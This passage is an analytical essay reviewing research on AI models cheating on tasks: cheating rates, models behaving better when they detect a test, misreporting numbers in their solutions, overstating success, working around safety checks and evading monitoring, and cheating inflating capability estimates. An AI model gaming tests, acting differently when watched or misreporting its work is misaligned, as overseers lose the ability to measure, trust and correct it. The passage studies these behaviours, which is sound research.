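These low rates are less reassuring because models can behave differently outside tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured an average cheating rate of about 10% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same sentence, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took only a couple of days.

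One explanation is that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it detects that it is being watched. Ofria's organisms evolved a similar behavior when they stopped copying themselves on the test inputs. A more innocent explanation is that the added sentence works as an instruction, by indicating that the model's conduct matters as well as its answer. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers in its own solutions, which made the cheating harder to spot. This is some evidence against the innocent explanation.

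cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes a related result from Anthropic. In 43% of its test transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, which is what a reader would need to know to correct the measured rates.

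Figures from ordinary use are scarcer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Monitoring inside the company found it working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce that found severe cases of overstated success or evaded monitoring in nearly 2% of real coding transcripts. These figures are closer than they look because the first is a rate per response and the second a rate per transcript. If a coding session contains 100 responses, and the bad ones all fall in different sessions, a rate of 0.01% per response becomes 1% per session.

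Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement about capability. *EvilGenie* found that models which solved more problems generally cheated less, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks. Rogero describes another benchmark on which models that behaved well on the standard tasks started cheating again on harder versions. A model has little reason to exploit a test it can pass honestly, so its cheating rate on any fixed test should fall as it improves, even if it cheats as much as ever on problems at the limit of its ability.

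The fourth premise is more plausible when restated in those terms. Unintended solutions are most likely when a system can find an exploit but not the intended solution. This fits the older cases, since Sims's creatures could fall but could not yet walk, and circuits that failed to oscillate could still pick up a signal. It also means that stronger models will keep producing exploits as long as people give them problems they can't quite solve.

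Testing the restated premise requires a measure of capability that cheating has not inflated, and such a measure is becoming harder to get. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it discarded the runs with cheating. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.
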